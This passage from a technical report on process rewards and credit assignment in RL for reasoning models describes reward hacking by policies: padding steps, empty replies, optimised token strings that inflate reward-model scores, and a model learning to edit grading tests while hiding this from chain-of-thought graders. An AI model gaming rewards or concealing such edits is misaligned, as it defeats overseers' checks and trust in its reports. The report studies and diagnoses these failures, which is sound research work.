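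The difference between value and progress matters most in a search that keeps only a few partial solutions, because the search compares steps taken from different states. In RL, the two scores give the same expected update if each step gets credit only for its own score, since the value before the step acts as a baseline. The updates differ if the algorithm also adds the scores of later steps. The intermediate values then cancel in a sum of progress, so it depends only on the final result, while a sum of values also rewards writing extra steps.

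A correct step can receive no credit for progress, even when the answer depends on it. If the policy always begins the pay problem with "40 × 10 = 400", writing this step does not change its chance of success, so the credit is zero. This is fine for training, because the policy has nothing to learn there. In an example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, one step contains the key insight, and the policy always reaches the right answer after it. The later steps therefore receive no credit, although they are all needed.

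Zero credit does more harm on a problem that the policy never solves. The chance of success is zero at every cut, so an excellent first step gets the same credit as a useless one, even though a human labeller would tell them apart.

Extra reasoning steps can also lower accuracy. In *Learning to Think*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of two 1.5-billion-parameter models into up to 30 segments, stopped it after each one and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy peaked after about 16 to 20 segments and then declined, and on the easiest questions long reasoning could lower it by more than five points. Their method rewards each segment for raising the chance of a correct answer and penalises excessive updates. It estimates this reward from changes in the model's parameters, which avoids sampling continuations. They report that the method performed about 3.7 per cent better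 than outcome-reward methods such as GRPO, with half the tokens.

Making the policy answer immediately after a segment measures something different from letting it continue. A segment that sets up a long calculation might help little if the policy must answer immediately, but a lot if it can finish the calculation.

### Measuring progress with another policy

If the policy's own progress adds nothing to the expected update, why did VinePPO help? It replaced a poor critic with better estimates, so each update came closer to the one that the outcome reward calls for. Setlur and colleagues want a different update, so they measure progress under a second policy, which they call the prover. Step $a$ in state $s$ gets the effective reward

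$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

The prover affects the average update only because each step gets credit for its own progress and not for later progress. If later progress counted too, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving only the final result, and the prover would have no effect on the average update. Leaving out later progress also means that the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies. Training can reward steps that help the prover but not the policy, so broadly the same steps must help both.

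It must also be able to tell the steps apart. A prover that always succeeds sees no difference between a good step and a bad one, and neither does a prover that always fails. One way to build a prover is to sample $K$ answers from the policy and count a success if any is correct, which turns a chance of $p$ into $1-(1-p)^K$. With the assumed true chances for the pay problem, the step with 22 in it then scores:

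| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.600 | 0.050 | −0.550 |
| Best of 4 | 0.974 | 0.185 | −0.789 |
| Best of 32 | 1.000 | 0.806 | −0.194 |

In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best-of-4 prover also beat best-of-2 and best-of-32. A stronger model is not necessarily a better prover either. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself as the prover.

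For RL, Setlur and colleagues used dense rewards from a model trained to predict the prover's progress, which again required many continuations. The 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models improved by 11 and 15 per cent over their starting points, at least 7 per cent more than with an outcome reward model. They also matched the accuracy of outcome-reward training about six times faster. The smallest model was the best prover for both, even though the policies surpassed it within a few updates.

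The gains were much larger than the 1 to 2 per cent that Setlur and colleagues attribute to earlier automated step rewards. But the experiments used 2024 models on one family of maths problems, and the benefit depends on finding a suitable prover. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded value under a strong prover instead of progress, the policy learned to only rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve it.

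### Sharing continuations in a tree

VinePPO discards its continuations after using them to compute a value. If the continuations are sampled as a tree, the policy can also train on them. The policy writes a few alternative first steps, branches again from each, and continues until every branch has an answer. The value of a branching point is the average reward of the answers below it.

Suppose the policy samples two first steps for the pay question, two second steps after each first step, and two endings after each second step. One first step is the usual "40 × 10". The other is "45 × 12 = 540", which wrongly applies the overtime rate to all 45 hours.

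| First step | Second step | Correct endings | Credit for the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 10 | 5 × 12 | 2 of 2 | +0.5 |
| 40 × 10 | 5 × 22 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 |
| 45 × 12 | Keeps 540 | 0 of 2 | −0.25 |
| 45 × 12 | Starts again | 1 of 2 | +0.25 |

The values after the two first steps are 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting the overall average of 0.375 gives these steps credits of +0.125 and −0.125. Eight answers provide credit estimates for six different steps. However, the answers are less varied because those from the same branch share their opening, and estimates based on two endings per branch are very rough.

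According to Zhang, Segment Policy Optimization (SPO; Guo et al., 2025) splits the reasoning where it moves from one subproblem to another and compares responses that share the text up to that point. This requires far fewer estimates than scoring every token. TEMPO (Tran et al., 2025) branches at decision points and passes the average results back up the tree. In 2026, AT²PO and CRAFT applied the idea to agents. AT²PO derives each turn's advantage from a tree search, and CRAFT compares runs that branched from the same point.

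### Compared with what?

A step has no single true credit, because Zhang's measure of causal credit depends on the stated alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{with } a) - R(\text{with } a')\,\big|\,\text{same state},\ a'\sim q,\ \rho\big].$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy took, $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution $q$, and $\rho$ covers everything after the action, including which policy continues, for how long, and how the verifier scores the result.

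In the pay problem, the credit for "5 × 22" is 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 when compared with whatever the policy would usually write at that point, 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 when compared with "5 × 12", and zero when compared with another mistake that has the same chance of recovery. All three numbers are right, so readers can't tell which one a paper measured if it reports "the credit" without naming the alternative. Methods based on changes in value compare the step with what the policy would usually write, so the credit for the same text changes as the policy learns.

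Zhang proves that averaging the difference between paired continuations gives an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both start from the same state and everything in $\rho$ is the same for both. Restoring the state is hard because a model that is given partial text recomputes its internal state, which may not exactly match the state in the original run. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), who shows that this mismatch can add noise to token-level credit. Developers can repeat supposedly identical restarts to measure how much the results vary, and any credit smaller than that variation is unreliable. For a short maths problem, the sampling error from using only a few continuations is probably a bigger concern than inexact restarts.

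Hidden state can cause worse trouble. Suppose an agent looks up the overtime rate in one of two payroll databases. A setting that never appears in the transcript decides which one it queries, and every recorded run succeeds. Two different explanations fit these records:

| Hidden setting | Database queried | Result | Other database, explanation 1 | Other database, explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
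| On | New | Success | Would fail | Would succeed |
| Off | Old | Success | Would succeed | Would fail |

Under the first explanation, the new database always works and the old one works half the time, so choosing the new one has a credit of +0.5. Under the second, the credit is −0.5. The transcripts are identical under both explanations, so no method that reads only transcripts can determine even the sign of the credit. Zhang's second result uses this construction.

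The example assumes that the hidden setting influences the agent's choice. In ordinary RL, the policy samples its action from the text it has read, so hidden conditions can affect the choice only through that text. If the log contains all of that text and the policy tries each database in some runs, comparing many runs can still show which database works better on average. Demonstrations are more prone to the problem because an expert may choose a database based on information missing from the recorded text, such as a colleague's mention of an outage.

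### Agents that use tools over many turns

Restarting from text works for a maths solution because the text contains nearly all of the state. An agent also changes things outside its transcript. If it has already submitted a timesheet, restarting from an earlier turn could submit the timesheet twice or fail because it already exists. An accurate estimate therefore requires a saved copy of the whole environment at that turn, including files, databases and login sessions. Some environments, such as live websites, cannot be saved this way.

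Tool responses also add randomness to the estimates. Suppose an agent has a 0.70 chance of success before it queries the payroll database. The query returns the rate 80 per cent of the time, which raises the chance to 0.90, and otherwise times out, which lowers it to 0.40. The average chance after the query is 0.80, so the correct credit for the query is +0.10. But in a run where the query times out, the measured change is −0.30, which would punish the agent for a good decision. This problem does not arise in pure text generation, where the chosen token fully determines the next state. For an agent, the developer has to repeat the query as well as the steps after it, or average over many similar runs.

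Zhang describes several ways to avoid re-running the environment, each with a weakness:

| Method | Where the credit comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM (2025) | A network learns to predict the value of each turn from the next | Errors in one prediction carry over to others |
| GiGPO (2025) | Runs that reach a matching state are compared with each other | States that look the same may differ in hidden ways |
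| HCAPO (2026) | A language model imagines alternatives after seeing the whole run | The credit depends on what that model imagines |

AgentPRM reports eight times better sample efficiency than training on Monte Carlo labels, and GiGPO reports gains over GRPO on household and shopping tasks. Neither result shows that the credit given to each step matches its causal effect, though a method can be useful for training even if it doesn't. Zhang recommends taking a small set of tasks where the environment can be saved, and checking estimates that need little compute against the results of restarting from those saved states. For the payroll agent, a developer could copy a test database, re-run a few dozen turns with different queries, and see whether the estimates at least correctly separate the turns that helped from those that hurt.

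## Reward hacking and unstable training

Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum of the scores. Five steps that score 0.9 each give a return of 4.5, while twelve steps that score 0.8 each give 9.6, even though each of the twelve is worse. The policy can therefore raise its return by writing more steps, splitting long steps into short ones, or favouring whichever kind of step scores best, none of which works when only the final answer is scored.

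### Padding when step scores add up

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed reward hacking when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on maths problems. They added a process reward model's score at the end of each step to the reward for a correct answer. Responses became longer and had more steps. One response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence began with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. The response's return was 146.42, while a correct answer was worth only 5.

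They tried two repairs. Let $S_k$ be the score of step $k$ in a solution of $K$ steps. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(S_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

Ordinary steps then earn nothing and bad ones cost something, so extra steps can never raise the total. The difference method, which Gao and colleagues call Delta, subtracts the score of the next step:

$$r_k = S_k - S_{k+1}\ \ (k<K-1), \qquad r_{K-1} = S_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0.$$

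Adding these rewards from step $k$ to the end leaves only $S_k$. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and the final result, and later padding adds nothing to it. Here are the totals for the two invented solutions, along with the minimum score, which another method uses:

| How the scores combine | Five steps at 0.9 | Twelve steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| Sum after clipping with $\eta = 0.85$ | 0 | −0.6 |
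| Sum of differences | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both fixes have limits. Clipping with a threshold of 0.7 would give both solutions zero reward, while a threshold of 0.95 would make the reward for every step negative, so the policy would gain by writing fewer steps. The difference method stops rewards from accumulating, but a step that adds nothing and scores 0.98 still gets more credit than a difficult, useful step that scores 0.6.

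The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most likely token and when it samples. Every trained version also received the reward for correct answers.

| Added reward | Most likely token (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| None | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Step scores, after one epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7 | 27.1 |
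| Normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Clipped | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Differences | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Clipped, then differences | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The repairs clearly prevent the collapse, but it is less clear whether the process reward then adds anything. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the best version beats the correctness reward alone by less than one point, which is close to the sampling error on a test of this size. Across six Qwen models, however, adding the process reward with both repairs beat using the correctness reward alone on every measure except one model's greedy accuracy.

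Gao and colleagues also tested two older remedies on artificially padded solutions. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step failed because a nonsense step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total reward after a penalty of 0.5. Dividing the total reward by the solution's length failed when a solution repeated its last sentence often enough, presumably because the copies scored above the solution's average.

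*BoT-GRPO* (2026) gives a score of zero to every step after the first mistake in a maths solution, so a policy cannot collect rewards for work built on an error. But if the return is the sum of the step scores, the policy could still increase it by padding the solution before the first mistake.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished answers, they often rank each answer by its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, apply the same rule in training. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

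$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

In practice they multiply each score by a weight proportional to $\exp(-r_i/T)$, with $T = 0.1$, and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. Almost all the weight falls on the lowest-scoring step, so the sum of the weighted scores is close to the lowest score.

Their process reward model can give negative scores. With invented scores for a wordier version of the faulty pay solution, the two kinds of return are:

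| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | +0.9 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Plans to add regular and overtime pay | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 40 × 10 = 400 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 × 22 = 110 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 400 + 110 = 510 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The sum rewards the preliminary steps and penalises the calculations, including the correct one. A policy trained on it would learn to plan without ever solving the problem, as Cheng and colleagues observed. The minimum removes this incentive but makes credit assignment less precise, because the correct first calculation gets the same return as the mistake, much as it would with an outcome reward.

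In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when some problems also had a verifier. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. Min-form training remained stable for over 200 steps. The next table gives the same average for the best checkpoint of each run. "Both" means process rewards on all problems and verified answers on a tenth of them.

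| Starting model | Before | Process reward | Verifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

In the middle row, the combination's 5-point lead over the verifier depends almost entirely on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it solved nine more than either reward alone. Its lead over the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. For the two other models, the lead on those four benchmarks is about 3.5 points, which is better evidence that the combination helps. The runs with process rewards also matched the verifier's accuracy on MATH500 in about 30 per cent as many steps. That comparison leaves out the resources needed for the reward model, which Cheng and colleagues trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

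Scoring a response by its minimum step reward can also be exploited. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so one safe step scores at least as high as the same step followed by a solution. At training step 270, the policy trained on process rewards alone began to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Its process reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model reading left to right, which means that its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. They saw this failure in every run without a verifier. Using a verifier on a tenth of the problems prevented it, because an empty response to one of those problems earns no reward for correctness.

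Later evidence on process rewards in RL is mixed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting answers, but that their advantage in RL is less clear and outcome rewards can do better. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) studies models that write by gradually filling in masked text and reports the familiar result that reward from a pretrained process reward model rose steadily while task performance did not.

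### Attacks on process reward models

Developers usually judge a process reward model by how well it finds errors or ranks solutions. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests do not show how the model behaves when text is optimised against its score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying three levels of pressure to open process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families.

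The mildest test used edited versions of existing solutions. Rephrasing the solutions or changing their wordiness moved most scores by less than 0.1, as it should. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered Skywork's score by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. Inserting false assumptions lowered Qwen's score by the full 1.0 in some cases and barely changed it in others, while Skywork's penalties were generally weaker.

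Next they searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution, using the reward model's gradients. The figures are average scores on problems from AIME 2024:

| Reward model | Without added tokens | With optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 (100 tokens) |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.352 (50 tokens) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 (100 tokens) |

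The string that inflated the smallest model's scores also did so on AIME 2025, raising them from 0.305 to 0.924. Such strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words like "Therefore". Qwen's model was resistant, perhaps because Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the overall score, and tokens that raise one step's score can lower another's.

Qwen's process reward model resisted this attack but was still exploited in RL. In their last test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a process reward model as the only source of reward. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, and the team attributes about 43 per cent of the gain in reward to style. The policy trained with Skywork's reward model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, while the one trained with Qwen's made few errors because it wrote very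 little.

This is a harsh test because a model of that size can solve almost no AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, which seems too strong given that Skywork's model did detect mismatched questions. But the experiment does show that a high process reward alone is not evidence of correct answers.

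A developer can avoid some of these weaknesses by computing the step rewards instead of learning them. *The Imitation Game* (2026) takes its rewards from checkpoints in executed code. With GRPO, these rewards gave better results on general reasoning and maths than an outcome reward or two learned process reward models. The approach works only for tasks whose intermediate results a program can calculate.

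### How other failures look during training

The choice of baseline, independently of the reward model, can push a policy toward responses with fewer steps. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step as a baseline at every step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.8. A five-step response ends up with 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2, and a one-step response with 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. The policy learned to put its entire solution in one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Using a baseline for each token, averaged over the maximum length, removed this bias.

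Repetition can set in suddenly. In a run that combined a verifier with doubled process rewards, correct responses showed no heavy repetition until step 361, when the verifier began to accept some long, repetitive responses because their final answers were right. Training collapsed at step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. The share of *accepted* responses that repeat themselves or reach the length limit is the useful warning sign, because incorrect responses had been long and repetitive well before the collapse.

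A model that imitates the expert's style without the substance, for example by copying phrasing, is harder to detect from a graph. The reward rises, the length may stay normal, and the responses read well. A developer can test for this by changing a number in each of a few dozen solutions and comparing the scores before and after. If the scores barely change, the reward model is responding to something other than the mathematics.

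A reward model can also pass all these checks at the start and fail later. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model is trained on only a tiny fraction of them. As the policy changes, it writes text further from those examples, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The failure isn't visible in the reward curve, because the same model produces the curve. Math-Shepherd's reward model showed a related decline after RL.

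### Instability without hacking

In reward hacking, training raises the measured reward but not the quality it is meant to measure. Training can also fail because the updates are too noisy or too large, in which case the measured reward tends to fall or fluctuate.

Dense scores can add noise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the return in REINFORCE as an unbiased but high-variance estimate. If each of 1,000 token scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the first token's return has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{1000}$, or about 3.2, compared with a difference of only 1 between a verifier's rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

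A token's return also depends on its position, because early tokens collect more of the later rewards. Four equally good steps with a reward of 0.5 each have returns of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Subtracting their average of 1.25 gives +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. These offsets cancel over many rollouts, but in a small batch they make whatever openings the policy happened to sample more likely and the sampled endings less likely.

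An accurate critic would remove this pattern, but VinePPO's tests showed that few critics are accurate enough. Cheng and colleagues compared several ways to compute the advantage in their combined runs. The version with a critic learned a little more slowly, and its forward and backward passes took about 30 per cent longer, but it was slightly steadier over the last 50 steps. REINFORCE++, which in their version does not subtract a group average, had a spike around step 220.

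When dense and outcome rewards are mixed, the dense rewards can outweigh the outcome reward. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, a correct answer earned 5 and a step could earn nearly 1, so six good steps could add up to more than a correct answer. Normalising each kind of reward separately, as GRPO does within a group, does not solve the problem, because it magnifies trivial differences between process totals, as with the web agent's similarity scores. The normalised run in Gao and colleagues' table seemed to be training well after two epochs but had collapsed by the fifth. Results also depend on the base model, as R-AIRL's dense runs showed.

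The policy's entropy can fall too low or rise too high during training. Rewarding a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy. If entropy collapses, the rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical, and GRPO has few reward differences to learn from. Eight independent rollouts all get the same result less than 1 per cent of the time at a success rate of 50 per cent, but 92 per cent of the time at a success rate of 99 per cent. Dense scores can still separate such rollouts, but this helps only if the scores are right. If entropy rises too far, the policy starts to sample strange tokens, unlike those the reward model and critic were trained on.

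### Paying for the process only when the answer is right

A verifier can control when the process reward counts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, train a model to write its reasoning and then a program. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}}=1]\cdot R_{\text{process}},$$

where $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A separate model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. It learned from pairs in which another language model had deliberately improved or damaged a piece of reasoning.

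Fan and colleagues compared this hard gate with two alternatives over 500 steps. The process reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps when they simply added it, while coding performance stagnated. Multiplying the process reward by the fraction of tests passed also did worse than the hard gate. With the hard gate, the process reward rose slowly and coding performance improved with it.

| Model and benchmarks | Before | GRPO with the verifier | With gated process reward |
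|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, code | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

The coding model also used 23.4 per cent fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the one trained without process rewards. The gain on maths comes from two of three benchmarks. On one of these, AIME 2024, the gain is two problems.

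These results are notable because the process reward model was not very good. In 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that the researchers had checked by hand, it scored the sound reasoning higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. A gate limits the harm such a model can do, because a policy cannot get the model's reward with a program that fails. VARL applies the same principle by multiplying the verifier's score by a critic's score.

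The gate has two drawbacks besides the extra model. If all the programs in a group fail, they all get a process reward of zero, so the method doesn't help on problems the policy never solves, where partial credit would be most useful. If they all pass, GRPO can magnify trivial differences between their process scores.

### Other defences and their costs

Updating the reward model on new rollouts directly addresses the errors that arise when the policy's outputs no longer resemble the reward model's training data. PRIME does this with fresh verifier labels. Its training was stable, but in Cheng and colleagues' comparison the published PRIME model averaged 48.9 per cent, close to the 48.3 per cent they got with a verifier alone on the same base model. This comparison is weak because the two runs differed in data and settings. Updating requires a second trainable model and a continuing supply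 of trustworthy labels. The reward model can also forget how to detect exploits the policy used earlier, as RARO's critic did without its replay buffer.

KL penalties take little compute, but they did not prevent the failures above. Gao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, and Cheng and colleagues used 0.001. Even the larger value may be too small. Suppose the policy writes a one-token padding step with 100 times the reference model's probability. The penalty is $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.46$, while the step may earn 0.98. The coefficient would have to exceed 0.21 to make that step unprofitable, and a penalty that strong would also hold back useful changes. After 50 such steps, the reference model might also assign high probability to another, which would reduce the penalty to almost zero.

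Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also object that token-level KL penalties restrict the policy too much. Their reward model has an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short internal code. Training keeps the information that predicts human preferences and discards other information, such as the response's length. They then penalise responses whose codes lie far from those of the SFT model's responses. A response can use very different words without penalty as long as its code stays close to those codes.

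The distance measure accounts for how much the SFT codes normally vary. For a code with two independent components, a response that lies two standard deviations from the average on each has a squared distance of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. If the codes follow a normal distribution, 1.8 per cent of SFT responses would lie at least that far away. At three standard deviations on each, the squared distance is 18 and the share falls to about 0.01 per cent. Miao and colleagues flag a response when this share is below 1 per cent, and treat the proportion of flagged responses as a sign of hacking.

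Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses stood out as outliers in this way. GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses, so the result partly depends on the accuracy of its labels. The tests covered reward models that score whole responses for human preference, and the result may not carry over to models that score reasoning steps. A developer also has to retrain the reward model. A response much better than the SFT model's could look like an outlier too.

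Early stopping requires a measure that the policy is not trained on, but no new model. In the run that ended in "Thank you.", Cheng and colleagues recorded the verifier's result without using it as a reward, and its fall at step 270 was the signal to stop. Stopping early gives up any improvement that further training might have brought. Checkpoints need to be frequent because the repetition collapse took about five updates, whereas Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps. For tasks without a verifier, the share of outliers can serve as the signal, or people can compare samples at intervals.

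### Rewarding the text of the reasoning

Developers and safety researchers read a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, to find out how it reached an answer and whether it cheated. Many dense rewards apply directly to this text. Training on these rewards may improve the reasoning, but may also make the text a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

If a model can edit the tests that grade its code, and a grader penalises reasoning about doing so, the model can avoid the penalty either by leaving the tests alone or by editing them without mentioning it. The grader receives the same text in both cases, so its reward cannot favour the honest response. If editing the tests also earns the reward for passing them, the response with the unmentioned edit scores higher. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy can learn to hide its edits without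 any intention to deceive.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that it keeps graders from seeing the chain of thought. This removes direct training pressure on the chain of thought, but some indirect pressure remains. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, and an outcome reward changes the probability of every token before the result.

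The policy rules out process reward models that read the chain of thought and rewards for matching an expert's private reasoning. It still allows several methods in this report. RARO's critic reads only final answers, and in the bug-fixing task VARL removed the reasoning before its critic read the code. A developer could also have the model write out a solution after its private reasoning and score only the steps of that solution.

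A correct answer does not guarantee that the reasoning before it is accurate. While building their test set, Fan and colleagues found programs that passed the tests after flawed reasoning, and programs that did not implement the plan the model had just described. They discarded the mismatched cases from the test set, but in training the gate checks only that the program passes, so well-written reasoning is rewarded even when the passing program does something else. A developer who rewards reasoning text should at least track how often the program does not match the reasoning.

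### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and number of steps rise together, accuracy does not | Summed scores reward padding | Add nonsense steps to correct solutions and see whether the total rises |
| Responses shrink to a phrase or nothing while reward stays high | The minimum score or a length bias favours stopping | Score an empty response and "Thank you." |
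| The whole solution becomes one long step | The baseline penalises each additional step | Compute the advantage of one solution split into one step and into five |
| Accepted responses reach the length limit or repeat themselves | The verifier checks only the final answer | Read the longest accepted responses and go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Process reward approaches its maximum early, accuracy stays flat | The policy exploits style | Change a number in correct solutions, or pair them with other questions, and rescore them |
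| Accuracy rises, then falls while reward keeps rising | The policy has outgrown a frozen reward model | Test the reward model's ranking on new rollouts with known answers |
| Reward and accuracy swing or drop together | Noisy scores, critic error or a badly scaled mixture | Record the dense and outcome parts of the advantage separately and repeat with other random seeds |
| Rollouts for the same prompt become nearly identical | Entropy collapse | Count the groups in which every rollout gets the same outcome |
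| Strange tokens appear and entropy climbs | Heavy penalties on likely tokens, or updates that are too large | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate |
| Reasoning scores improve but the answer does not follow from the reasoning | The reward acts on the text of the reasoning | Compare the stated plan with what the answer or program does |
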